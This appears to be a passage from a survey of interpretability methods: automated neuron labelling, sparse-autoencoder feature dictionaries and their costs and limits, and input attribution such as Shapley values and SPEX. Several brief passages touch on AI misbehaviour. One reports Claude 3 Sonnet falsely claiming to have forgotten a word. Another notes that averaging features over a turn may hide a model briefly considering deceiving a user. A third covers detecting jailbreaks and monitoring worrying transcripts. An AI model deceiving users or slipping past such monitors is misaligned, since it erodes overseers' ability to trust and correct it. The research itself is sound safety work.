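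Their main improvement was to write many candidate labels and keep the best. For one neuron in the last layer, the first five candidates included "specific terms related to technical information or official documentation", which scored 0.01, and a label about word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB", which scored 0.86. The excerpts came from several languages and had little else in common, so a single attempt could miss the pattern.

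Scoring that many candidates with a large general-purpose model would have cost too much, so Transluce trained a copy of the 8B Llama model to do only the simulation. This copy takes a label and an excerpt and predicts the activations for all the tokens in one pass. Transluce scored each candidate on 20 top excerpts and five random ones that the explainer had not been given.

Transluce then trained a better explainer through a technique called distillation. OpenAI's small model GPT-4o-mini wrote 50 candidate labels for each of 2,000 neurons, and the team fine-tuned it on the best ones. With 50 attempts, the fine-tuned version did as well as the original would have with about 150. It wrote 25 candidates for every label in the published set. In a second round of distillation, the team trained an 8B Llama model, which scored slightly higher still.

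On 100 random neurons, the automated labels scored an average of 0.61 and a human expert's scored 0.55. The expert, one of the researchers, could check scores and revise the labels, and took about 3.6 minutes per neuron. At that speed, writing all 917,504 labels would take about 55,000 hours. The whole automated run cost about $21,000, or 4.6 cents per neuron.

OpenAI's 0.151 and Transluce's 0.61 are not directly comparable, because Transluce labelled a different model, used a higher proportion of top excerpts in its scoring, and had a scorer trained for the task. When the simulator was a 70B Llama model not trained for the task, the same automated labels averaged 0.38 and the human ones 0.34. Because the automated labels beat the expert's with both scorers, their lead is better evidence of progress than the absolute scores. It doesn't show whether larger models are still harder to label,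 as OpenAI found.

### What labelling Llama 3.1 405B would cost

With two labels per neuron, the 6.7 million neurons of Llama 3.1 405B would need 13.4 million labels. As an illustration, suppose that each label takes 10,000 tokens and that the explainer is as large as the model itself. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter per token, so the total is

$$1.34 \times 10^{7} \times 10^{4} \times 2 \times 4.05 \times 10^{11} \approx 1.1 \times 10^{23}$$

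operations, or about 0.3 percent of the 3.8 × 10²⁵ that Meta spent on training. Transluce used more tokens than this: about 56,000 per label for writing 25 candidates, and about 59,000 more for scoring them, not counting the text of the labels themselves. The estimate depends heavily on these choices and on the size of the explainer.

| What the estimate includes | Tokens per label | Size of explainer and scorer | Share of training compute |
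|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrative case | 10,000 | 405B | 0.3% |
| Writing 25 candidates | 56,000 | 405B | 1.6% |
| Writing and scoring 25 candidates | 115,000 | 405B | 3.3% |
| Writing and scoring 25 candidates | 115,000 | 8B | 0.07% |

At Transluce's price per neuron, labelling every neuron in the 405B model would cost about $309,000. Finding each neuron's top excerpts would add little to that, because running ten billion tokens of text through the model would take about 0.02 percent of its training compute.

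The share should also fall as dense models grow. Let $n$ be the number of labels and $t$ the tokens per label, with $P$ parameters and $D$ training tokens as before. If the explainer is as large as the model it labels, $P$ cancels:

$$\frac{2Pnt}{6PD} = \frac{nt}{3D}$$

Under the Chinchilla recipe and the two-thirds rule, the share of training compute needed for labelling falls as $P^{-1/3}$, so a model with eight times the parameters would need half the share. Mixture-of-experts models can reverse this trend because they can gain neurons without more training text.

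At least for models like Llama, the obstacle may therefore be the quality of the labels rather than their number. More computing power improves quality only up to a point. Transluce found that the average score of the best candidate label levels off as the number of attempts grows. A better-informed explainer could raise that limit. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) found that models can learn to describe features outside their training data, and that access to their own internals helps. But that study used sparse-autoencoder features of an 8B model, so it is only indirect evidence about the neurons of a much larger one.

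### What the labels leave out

Labels written from the excerpts that activate a neuron most can miss what it does on other text. Choi and colleagues noticed that the neurons contributing most to an answer often had activations below the range their labels describe. They also found "bible" neurons active on text that had nothing to do with the Bible. Such labels could easily mislead someone who looks them up during an investigation.

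*Sparse Transformer* (2026) used a test that was more likely to include weaker activations. GPT-4o-mini labelled each neuron from its top excerpts, then used the label to pick out other excerpts on which the neuron was active. These were sampled in proportion to the strength of the activation. Guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. GPT-4o-mini was right 56.5 percent of the time for an ordinary dense model and 86.6 percent for a model designed so that few neurons are active at once. Changing how developers build models may therefore improve labels more than changing how researchers write them, though the test covered only 100 neurons per model.

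The choice of texts also affects the labels. Transluce searched chat conversations and web pages, so a neuron that responds mainly to something rare in both would get a label based on whatever else activated it. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, cite earlier work showing that different datasets can lead to inconsistent labels for the same unit. They also wrote new prompts for sparse-autoencoder features listed as "dead", meaning that no text in the reference dataset had activated them. The prompts activated 62 percent of the residual-stream features they tested.

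Labels that describe what triggers a neuron also leave out what the neuron does, as with the "John" neuron in Llama. OpenAI gave the example of a neuron that fires on full stops. It might make the model capitalize the next word, or it might count sentences.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested for this by turning a unit up while the model wrote, then asking a judge model which of three sets of text matched the label. They compared labels based on what activates a unit with labels based on the words it makes more likely. Transluce's labels were the best at predicting what activates Llama's neurons, passing that test 89.8 percent of the time, but labels based on output words were better at predicting effects. Combining the two kinds generally worked best. Even so, for units in feed-forward layers, the judge chose correctly only about 45 to 50 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for guessing.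 Some of those failures may come from the test, because turning up a single one of these units often changes the text very little.

Newer methods respond to these criticisms. *ADAG* (2026) uses one prompt to describe what activates a neuron and another to describe the continuations it contributes to. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption that a neuron has one meaning. It splits a draft label into separate conditions, groups similar ones, and revises each group's label several times using its score as feedback. It found about five meanings per neuron in Llama 3.1 8B but fewer than three in two smaller models, though these counts depend partly on how it groups the conditions.

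Writing five labels per neuron for Llama 3.1 405B would produce 33.5 million labels. At 10,000 tokens each, they would take only about 0.7 percent of the model's training compute, though repeated revisions would add to that. In the four layers of the 8B model that Liu and colleagues tested, revision raised the average score by about 0.05, to between 0.39 and 0.52.

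## Feature dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet, GPT-4 and Gemma 3

Sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a model's activations as sums of learned features, are the best-known attempt to find better units to label than neurons. Anthropic compares neurons to letters, features to the words they make up, and a model's internal states to sentences. Researchers have to train an autoencoder before they have any features to label, a step that labelling neurons doesn't require.

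### How a sparse autoencoder works

The earlier example stored "cat", "car" and "bread" in two neurons, along the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). A sparse autoencoder with three features could recover all three concepts. Its first layer, the encoder, computes an activation for each feature by taking a weighted sum of the model's activations, adding a constant and replacing negative results with zero. Its second layer, the decoder, multiplies each feature's direction by that feature's activation and adds up the results. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) write the two steps in *Scaling Monosemanticity* as

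$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{enc}_i \cdot x + b^{enc}_i), \qquad \hat{x} = b^{dec} + \sum_i f_i(x)\, W^{dec}_i$$

where $x$ is the model's list of activations, $f_i(x)$ is the activation of feature $i$, $W^{dec}_i$ is its direction, and $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction. ReLU is the step that replaces negative values with zero.

Nobody gives the autoencoder the directions. Training finds them by making the following quantity small on average over a very large number of tokens:

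$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\, \|W^{dec}_i\|$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second penalizes activity, which pushes the autoencoder to use few features at a time, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty includes the length of each direction, $\|W^{dec}_i\|$, because training could otherwise lower the penalty just by shrinking the activations and lengthening the directions.

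Suppose the two neurons have activations (−0.8, 1.8) and $\lambda$ is 0.2. If the encoder weights equal the three directions and the constants are zero, only "car" is active. The table compares this with two other ways to rewrite the same numbers.

| Version | "Cat" | "Car" | "Bread" | Reconstruction | Error | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder's output | 0 | 1.96 | 0 | (−0.98, 1.70) | 0.04 | 0.39 | 0.43 |
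| Exact reconstruction | 0.24 | 2.08 | 0 | (−0.80, 1.80) | 0 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| "Car" turned down | 0 | 1.86 | 0 | (−0.93, 1.61) | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.42 |

Adding a little "cat" would make the reconstruction perfect, but it would increase the penalty by more than it reduces the error, so training favours the simpler description. The last row has the lowest total even though its reconstruction is the worst. When one feature is active, the total is lowest if its activation is $\lambda/2$ below the value that fits best, so this penalty makes features look weaker than they are. Templeton and colleagues thought this "shrinkage" significantly harmed their results.

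In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI avoided the problem by dropping the penalty. Their encoder keeps the $k$ largest feature activations for each token and sets the rest to zero. Training then only has to minimize the reconstruction error.

### From 512 neurons to millions of features

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) at Anthropic began with about the simplest case, a transformer with one layer and 512 neurons. One neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

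The team had first tried to train models whose neurons would each have one meaning, by making few of them active at a time. The neurons stayed polysemantic. To explain why, they imagined a model with a single on-off neuron and four equally common contexts, each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires in only one context, the model predicts that token perfectly but has to guess among three in the other contexts, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it fires in two contexts, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore prefers the neuron with two meanings. (The much better labels in *Sparse Transformer* suggest that sparse designs can still help.)

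The team left the model unchanged and trained autoencoders on 8 billion samples of its neuron activations. The dictionaries had between 512 and 131,072 features, and the team studied one with 4,096 most closely. They argued that its typical feature was interpretable and that its features explained a nontrivial part of what the layer did. They took no position on whether the model is really made of such features or the features are a convenient description.

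In May 2024 Templeton and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. They trained three dictionaries on the residual stream at the middle layer. Two weeks later Gao and colleagues published theirs for GPT-4, trained on 40 billion tokens at a layer five-sixths of the way through the model.

| Model | Features in dictionary | Dead | Live features |
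|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 33,554,432 | 65% | 12 million |
| GPT-4 | 16 million | 7% | 15 million |

A feature counts as dead if it is never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. The largest Sonnet dictionary has 32 times as many features as the smallest but only about 11 times as many live ones. OpenAI kept more of its features alive, partly by initializing each feature's encoder weights parallel to its decoder direction. Its dictionary was half the size of the largest Sonnet dictionary but had more live features. Some "dead" features may be active, but rarely, since a concept that comes up once in 100 million tokens would probably not appear in the sample.

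The best-known live feature in Sonnet responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in English, Japanese, Russian and other languages, and also in pictures, although the autoencoder was trained only on text. When the researchers set it to ten times its highest normal activation, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. Another feature responds to many kinds of errors in several programming languages, and turning it up made the model report an error in correct code. Experiments like these test a feature's label much more severely than a correlation score does, because the researchers wrote the label from the texts that activate the feature and then used it to predict how the feature affects the output.

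Templeton and colleagues also compared 100 random features with 100 random neurons. Claude 3 Opus, a larger model, labeled each one and then predicted its activations on new text. Its predictions were significantly better for the features. For 82 percent of the features tested, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3 with the feature, so most features did not simply duplicate a single neuron.

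Strong activations usually fit a feature's label, but weak ones often don't. For example, the Golden Gate Bridge feature is weakly active on other San Francisco landmarks. It is harder to check whether a feature is active every time its concept is present than to check whether its activations fit the label.

### How many concepts are missing

Claude 3 Sonnet can list all the boroughs of London, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60 percent of them in the model's largest dictionary.

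To see which concepts were missing, "Scaling Monosemanticity" looked for features for 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals and foods) and counted how often each word occurred in text similar to the training data. Common concepts nearly always had a feature and rare ones usually did not. A concept had an even chance of having its own feature when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live features. With 12 million live features, that is a little under one occurrence in 12 million tokens. The paper estimates that capturing a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would take about a billion live features.

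Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a similar number in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), writing that "there may actually be a billion or more concepts in even a small model". Amodei compared this with the more than 30 million features found in Sonnet, which would be 3 percent of a billion, or 1.2 percent counting only live features. The billion is Amodei's belief, and he gives no calculation for it. OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024) had said that a full map of a frontier model would need "billions or trillions of features".

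A dictionary can represent a concept without having a dedicated feature for it. Templeton and colleagues give the example of New York City, which a dictionary could identify by combining a feature for "large non-capital city" with one for "in New York state". But someone who searched the labels for New York City would not find it.

A billion features would be expensive. Both the encoder and the decoder need one weight for every feature and every number in the residual stream. For Llama 3.1 8B, whose residual stream has 4,096 numbers, that comes to

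$$2 \times 4{,}096 \times 10^9 \approx 8.2 \times 10^{12}$$

weights, or about a thousand times as many parameters as the model itself has, to cover one layer.

Training compute would rise faster than the number of weights, because the compute per token grows with the number of features and a larger dictionary also needs more text to learn its rarer features. If the text has to grow in proportion to the features, as Templeton and colleagues suggest, going from 12 million live features to a billion multiplies the training compute by about 7,000. For GPT-4 dictionaries, Gao and colleagues found that the tokens needed grow more slowly, as the number of features to the power 0.65. That would make the factor about 1,500, but they expect the trend to break at some point, because otherwise there would be less and less text for learning each new feature.

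Templeton and colleagues concluded that finding all of Sonnet's features in all layers with their method would take much more compute than training Sonnet did. They called this untenable and said the field needs far more efficient algorithms. Both teams raised the idea of building the autoencoder as a mixture of experts, so that each token passes through only part of the dictionary.

### What a dictionary leaves unexplained

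The usual test of coverage replaces the model's activations with the dictionary's reconstruction and measures how much worse the model predicts text. Researchers often report the result as the share of loss "recovered":

$$\frac{L_{zero} - L_{dictionary}}{L_{zero} - L_{model}}$$

Here $L_{model}$ is the model's normal loss, $L_{dictionary}$ is its loss when the dictionary's reconstruction replaces that layer's activations, and $L_{zero}$ is its loss when researchers set those activations to zero. GPT-4's 16-million-feature dictionary scores 98.2 percent.

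The 98.2 percent figure is so high mainly because the baseline, zeroing the residual stream, destroys the model's performance. In a made-up example, the loss is normally 2.0 and rises to 12.0 when the layer is zeroed. Recovering 98.2 percent of that difference leaves a loss of 2.18, and the rise of 0.18 can still correspond to a large drop in ability.

Gao and colleagues therefore asked how much pretraining compute an ordinary model would need to reach the same loss. By this measure, GPT-4 with its dictionary matched a model trained on a tenth of the compute. The compute-equivalent measure is much more informative than the percentage recovered. It still favors the dictionary, though, because the test replaces activations at only one layer and leaves the rest of the original network in place.

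They also tested how well explanations of the features could account for the behaviour of GPT-2 small, an early model with 12 layers. A program described each feature as a set of token patterns with wildcards, predicted the feature's activations from the patterns, and passed the predictions through the decoder. This explained more of the model's behaviour than pairs of neighbouring tokens could, but that is a weak baseline. Such patterns are too simple to describe most abstract features, so the result is better evidence of what explanations that take little compute can do than of what the features are like.

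It is not clear that larger dictionaries would close the gap. Gao and colleagues fitted a formula for the reconstruction error, as a share of the variation in GPT-4's activations, given $n$ features of which $k$ are active per token:

$$L(n,k) = e^{-0.50 + 0.26\ln k - 0.017\ln n - 0.042 \ln k \ln n} + e^{-1.32 - 0.085 \ln k}$$

The second term doesn't depend on $n$, so a larger dictionary can't reduce it. The table gives the errors the formula predicts. The billion-feature column extrapolates far beyond the sizes of the trained dictionaries.

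| Active features per token | 16 million features | 1 billion features | Limit at any size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 30% | 25% | 20% |
| 256 | 21% | 18% | 17% |

The limit is uncertain. A separate fit of error against training compute levels off at 9 percent. Gao and colleagues suggest that some of the activations may be noise or have a structure that a sum of a few directions can't capture. Noise would not need explaining, but the large drop in GPT-4's equivalent compute suggests that at least part of what this dictionary missed was useful to the model.

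They also trained dictionaries on a series of models that share GPT-4's design. With $k$ fixed, dictionaries for larger models needed more features to reach the same error, and their error fell more slowly as features were added. This is probably the most worrying scaling result for whether interpretability can keep pace.

### One concept or eleven

Larger dictionaries add new concepts and also divide existing features into more specific ones, which researchers call feature splitting. Sonnet's smallest dictionary has one feature for San Francisco, the middle one has two and the largest has eleven. The larger dictionaries also have earthquake features with no counterpart in the smallest.

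Feature splitting makes Amodei's figure of a billion hard to interpret. If a dictionary can divide San Francisco into eleven features, a larger one may divide it into a hundred, and the number of features would then depend on the researcher's choice of dictionary size as much as on the model. Gao and colleagues describe an extreme case in which an infinitely large dictionary reconstructs every list of activations perfectly, with one feature for each, but explains nothing.

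A related problem is feature absorption, in which a general feature fails to activate where it should because a more specific feature activates instead. Matryoshka training reduces this by nesting small dictionaries inside larger ones and requiring each to reconstruct the activations on its own, so that general features continue to cover the specific cases.

### Labels for a few hundred dollars

Labelling the features is cheap by comparison. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) describes EleutherAI's pipeline, which gives a 70B Llama model 40 short excerpts that activate a feature, with the active tokens marked, and has it write a label. The paper puts the cost at $200 per million features, lower than the group's earlier estimate. At that price, labelling Sonnet's 34-million-feature dictionary would cost under $7,000,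 and labelling a billion features would cost $200,000.

They also replaced OpenAI's compute-heavy simulation with tests that need less compute. A typical feature is active in fewer than 0.01 percent of contexts, so predicting its activity mostly means predicting whether it is active at all. In "detection", a model reads the label and picks out the excerpts that activate the feature. In "fuzzing", it judges whether the tokens marked in an excerpt are the ones that activate the feature. A label that names the right words but misses their context can do well on fuzzing and worse on detection, so using both tests helps show what is wrong with a label.

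The rarest features are hard to label, whatever each label costs, because someone first has to find text that activates them. In a sample of 10 million tokens, 30 percent of the features in a 131,000-feature dictionary for Gemma 2 9B were active no more than 200 times, and 15 percent were never active. In a 16,000-feature dictionary, only about 10 percent were active that rarely. The choice of text explains some of this inactivity. On text closer to the dictionary's training data, only 1 percent of the larger dictionary's features were never active.

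Labels based on excerpts from the full range of activations, instead of only the strongest, are less narrow but sometimes too broad to mean much. Some features, like some neurons, are easier to understand from their effects on the model's output. One Gemma feature makes the model write words related to reputation, but no simple description fits the texts that activate it.

More recent work tries to improve the labels. In *Semantic Regexes*, Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025) replaced free text with a structured language and got labels that were as accurate as free-text ones but shorter and more consistent. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) had an AI agent propose competing labels and test them on prompts it wrote. They report that this produced better labels than writing them in one attempt.

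### The price of covering every layer

The Sonnet and GPT-4 dictionaries each cover one layer, while Google DeepMind has released sets that cover every layer of a model. Its first, Gemma Scope, came out in 2024 with more than 400 autoencoders and 30 million features for the 2B and 9B versions of Gemma 2, according to VentureBeat's *DeepMind's Gemma Scope peers under the hood of large language models*.

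Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (December 2025) extended this to every layer of every Gemma 3 model, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. It uses Matryoshka training and includes transcoders as well as autoencoders. Transcoders imitate what a layer computes and help researchers build circuits from features. Google DeepMind trained over a trillion parameters and stored about 110 petabytes of data to make the set. The five Gemma 3 sizes total about 44 billion parameters, so the tools have more than 20 times as many, though some of the tools are for separate chat versions.

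A large company can afford this for models of up to 27 billion parameters. But a trillion parameters is only about an eighth of what a billion-feature dictionary for one layer of Llama 3.1 8B would need. The release shows that researchers can cover every layer of a mid-sized model with dictionaries, but in far less detail than Amodei had in mind.

### When a simpler method worked better

Earlier in 2025, researchers at the same company had become much less enthusiastic about sparse autoencoders. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reasoned that if the features were close to the model's real concepts, they should help with some practical task. The task they chose was detecting whether a user of Gemma 2 9B wants to do harm, including when the user disguises the request with a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's safeguards.

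The team compared an ordinary linear probe, which learns a weighted sum of all the activations in the residual stream, with a detector that could use only one or a few features from a dictionary. Both learned from 4,046 examples, and the main test used 3,850 others from different datasets with different jailbreaks. The test also included harmless prompts that looked harmful, such as a request to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters. The team expected the features to do well on this test because a detector built from a few real concepts should be less likely to rely on accidental patterns in the training data.

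The linear probe was nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar jailbreaks. No single feature could separate even the training examples. A detector using about 20 features fitted the training data and did well on similar prompts, but did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones. Further training of the autoencoder on chat data closed only about half the gap.

The team also trained a linear probe on the dictionary's reconstruction instead of the original activations, and this probe did significantly worse on the unfamiliar prompts. This suggests that the autoencoder had lost information about harmful intent, so choosing better features would not have been enough.

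Other researchers had similar results. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* tested feature-based probes in settings where concepts are hard to detect, and found no consistent benefit from adding them to simpler methods. *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, on the same project, reports that promising results kept disappearing once the team found a strong simpler method to compare with. Smith and colleagues gave fundamental work on autoencoders lower priority and suggested that the field had invested too much in them.

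But the comparison suits linear probes, because the researchers already knew what they wanted to detect and had thousands of labelled examples. Templeton and colleagues had argued that a dictionary's advantage is finding things nobody thought to look for. In one of their tests, Sonnet falsely claimed to have forgotten a word, and the active features included one for internal conflict. Strengthening that feature made Sonnet say it still knew the word. Templeton and colleagues also built simple probes from the same few examples they had used to find certain features, but they couldn't interpret these probes and in most cases couldn't use them to change the model's behaviour as intended.

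Smith and colleagues' experience supports this use. The features helped them notice that their harmful and harmless prompts differed in formatting, such as ending with brackets. A detector could have relied on these differences, so they fixed the data before the comparison, which probably helped the linear probes. They think simpler methods might also have found the formatting problem, but they still recommend autoencoders for exploring unexplained failures.

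### Good labels for a network that has learned nothing

Another objection concerns the scores. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on models from the open Pythia family that had 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of those models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. A random network has learned nothing about language, so a good measure of understanding should give its features low scores.

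*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* found similar fuzzing scores for trained and random networks in many settings. The team used the same 70B Llama model as Paulo and colleagues to label 100 features from each autoencoder. The gap in scores between trained and random networks was larger for the smallest models and narrowed as the models grew. When the team gave each token a new random list of numbers every time it appeared, as a control, the scores fell close to chance.

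The control helps explain the result. In most random networks, the word "bank" still enters as the same list of numbers each time, so its activations share something wherever it appears. An autoencoder can find a feature for "bank" and a labeller can describe it correctly, but the label describes the input text rather than what the model has learned to do with it.

Heap and colleagues did find that features in the later layers of trained models responded to a wider range of distinct tokens, while those in random models responded to only one or a few. The abstract features in Sonnet are therefore unlikely to be artifacts of this kind. Steering is also better evidence than a fuzzing score, since a random network produces no sensible text for a feature to change. But researchers can run steering tests on only a small number of features by hand, and for the millions of others they rely on the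 scores that this experiment undermines.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) makes a broader version of this argument. Its title refers to a study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs and found apparently significant brain activity. They had tested thousands of points in the scan without correcting for the number of tests, so some were bound to look active by chance. Researchers can make the same mistake with feature dictionaries. If an irrelevant feature has a one in 10,000 chance of seeming to match some behaviour, searching 12 million live features will produce about 1,200 false matches.

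Correcting for the number of tests would fix that. The paper argues that interpretability has a deeper problem, because for many common questions a record of the model's computation fits more than one explanation. It recommends treating each explanation as a statistical claim about causes. Feature splitting seems to be an example of this problem, since one San Francisco feature or eleven narrower ones can describe the same activations, and good reconstruction doesn't show which description the model uses.

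### Averaging over a whole turn

Anthropic still uses sparse autoencoders. Its *Circuits Updates* (June 2026) calls them a valuable tool for characterizing safety-relevant behaviour. Anthropic's researchers find transcripts in which a model behaves worryingly, look for the features active in them, and use those features to monitor other transcripts or trace how the behaviour came about.

They complain that autoencoders produce too much to read. An autoencoder gives a separate set of active features for every token, so even a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of feature activations. Many of these concern syntax or word choice rather than safety.

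Der, Kamath and Thompson, working in Anthropic's fellows program, averaged the residual stream across all the tokens in each conversation turn and trained an autoencoder on these averages. If 100 features are active for each input, a 1,000-token answer yields 100 feature activations to read instead of 100,000.

They tested this on the middle layer of Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, using a large set of real chats. In one chat, a user asked for the highest number below 100 that doesn't contain a 9, and the model wrongly answered 95. The strongest features of an ordinary autoencoder were about digits and arithmetic, while the strongest turn-averaged feature was about wrong answers to number puzzles. The improvement held for turns 150 times longer than the average in training.

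Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the two methods on a larger set of turns. Using only the features, it picked the right turn out of ten 95 percent of the time with ordinary features and 74 percent with averaged ones. The ordinary features often contain specific words from the text, which makes this task easier. When asked which set described the turn more completely, it preferred the averaged features 77 percent of the time. This preference reflects which description seemed better and doesn't test whether the features caused anything the model did.

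Averaging may also hide short events. If a model considers deceiving the user for 50 tokens of a 5,000-token turn, those tokens make up 1 percent of the average, and the feature that would reveal this may not be among the few the autoencoder keeps.

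## Attributing an answer to parts of the input

Input attribution estimates which parts of the prompt led to an answer, without examining the model's internals. In its simplest form, someone masks parts of the prompt (replaces them with a placeholder), runs the model again and scores each part by how much the output changes. The parts can be words, sentences or documents, so their number depends on the length of the prompt, not the size of the model.

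### Dividing the credit among words

The best-known scoring rule is the Shapley value, which comes from game theory and treats words like players sharing a team's winnings. Let $v(T)$ be the model's output score when only the words in the set $T$ remain, and let $N$ be the set of all $n$ words. Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, give the value of word $i$ as

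$$\phi_i = \sum_{T \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{1}{n\binom{n-1}{|T|}}\,\bigl[v(T \cup \{i\}) - v(T)\bigr]$$

The bracket is what word $i$ adds to a set of other words. The fraction weights the sets so that each size counts equally.

Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, use the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress" from a film review. Suppose a model rates how positive the review is, and we mask only "never", "fails" and "impress". With made-up ratings:

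| Words kept | Rating |
|---|---|
| none | 0 |
| never | −1 |
| fails | −2 |
| impress | 3 |
| never, fails | 1 |
| never, impress | −3 |
| fails, impress | −3 |
| all three | 4 |

On its own, "fails" lowers the rating by 2. It adds 2 when "never" is already there, subtracts 6 when "impress" is, and adds 7 when both are. Its Shapley value is therefore

$$\tfrac{1}{3}(-2) + \tfrac{1}{6}(2) + \tfrac{1}{6}(-6) + \tfrac{1}{3}(7) = 1$$

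The same calculation gives 1.5 for "never" and 1.5 for "impress". The three values add up to 4, the difference between the full sentence and the fully masked one. But they make "fails" look mildly positive, when the pair "never fails" is what makes the sentence positive. Kang and colleagues point out this mistake in methods that score words only one at a time.

Calculating Shapley values exactly for an input of $n$ words takes $2^n$ model runs, because each word can be either included or left out. That is 8 runs for three words, about a million for 20 and about $10^{30}$ for 100. Thies and colleagues ran every combination only for inputs of up to 25 parts. For longer inputs, methods such as SHAP estimate Shapley values from a sample of the combinations.

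### What gradients give up

Integrated gradients, a method from 2017, avoids masking altogether. A gradient measures how quickly the output changes as one input number changes. Since a model turns each token into a list of numbers, a program can blend gradually from a neutral reference text to the real prompt and add up the gradients along the way:

$$IG_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

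Here $x_i$ is one number in a token's list, $x'_i$ is the matching number in the reference, and $F$ is the output. A token's score is the sum of the scores for the numbers in its list. Sampling 50 points along the path takes 50 forward and backward passes, regardless of the prompt's length.

The method saves computation by following only one path, along which all the words fade in together. It therefore never tests the sentence with "never" but without "fails", and the blends partway along the path don't match any real words. It also needs the model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on a closed model.

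Both kinds of score can mislead. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove that methods like SHAP and integrated gradients can do no better than random guessing for inferring how a model behaves. In the film review, for example, "fails" has the lowest Shapley value of the three words, but deleting it from the full sentence lowers the rating by 7, while deleting "impress" lowers it by only 3. Deleting a word and running the model again is a better way to find out what the deletion does. Bilodeau and colleagues likewise found that repeated runs can beat more complex methods when the question is specific.

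### Finding the few groups of words that matter

SPEX scores groups of words as well as single words. There are too many groups to test them all, so it assumes that only a few have much effect and that these are small, usually fewer than five words. This seems to hold fairly often. For film reviews of more than 1,000 words, SPEX found about 82 groups on average. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) also reports that the vast majority of interactions in language models are close to zero.

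The score of a group $T$ is its Fourier coefficient:

$$F(T) = \frac{1}{2^n}\sum_{S \subseteq N} (-1)^{|S \cap T|}\, v(S)$$

The coefficient for a pair of words is half the difference between the average rating when the model sees both or neither and the average when it sees exactly one. For "never" and "fails", these averages are 2 and −2.25, so the coefficient is 2.125. No single word has a coefficient above 0.375 in magnitude.

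The film-review calculation used all eight combinations. SPEX has to find the large coefficients from a small fraction of the possible combinations, so it uses three sets of 256 carefully chosen masks. Each set sorts all possible groups into 256 bins and gives only the total of the coefficients in each bin. If few groups matter, many bins contain just one large coefficient.

To find out which group of words a coefficient belongs to, SPEX repeats the masks but flips a chosen list of words, restoring those that were masked and masking those that were visible. A group's coefficient changes sign if the list contains an odd number of its words. For the pair "never" and "fails", flipping only "never" reverses the sign, while flipping both words leaves it unchanged. After many flips, each group has its own pattern of plus and minus signs.

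The smaller coefficients in a bin can flip some of the signs. SPEX therefore takes its lists from an error-correcting code, which lets it recover the right group despite a few wrong signs. It then subtracts that group's effect from every bin that contains the group, which may expose another group, and repeats until it finds no more.

For inputs of 974 to 1,992 parts, SPEX uses 55 flips in addition to the original masks, which takes 3 × 256 × 56 = 43,008 model runs. The number of flips grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, so an input of 93 to 215 parts still takes 31,488 runs.

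Kang and colleagues tested whether the recovered groups could predict the model's output on 10,000 new random masks. They scored the predictions with $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average. LIME, an earlier method, fits a separate weight to each part.

| Input | SPEX | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, 64–127 words | 0.87 | 0.66 | −1.17 |
| Film reviews, 1,024–2,047 words | 0.71 | 0.59 | −17.31 |
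| Questions about a paragraph, 512–1,023 words | 0.55 | 0.46 | −0.23 |
| Questions about several articles, 64–127 sentences | 0.63 | 0.53 | −0.31 |

SHAP's results look worse than they are, because Shapley values are meant to add up to the model's full output, not to predict its output when words are masked. On short inputs, older methods that check every small group did about as well as SPEX, so its main advantage is that it works on long ones. But only the film reviews had more than 1,023 parts, and that test used DistilBERT, a small classifier, while the other two used a 3B Llama model. A random mask also hides about half the words, so the test mostly measures how well SPEX predicts the model's response to badly damaged text.

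### Needing fewer runs

*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) cuts the number of runs by also assuming that if a group of three words matters, the pairs within it usually matter too. For the groups with the largest coefficients in film reviews and image captions, more than 80 percent of the smaller groups formed by removing one word also had coefficients among the largest.

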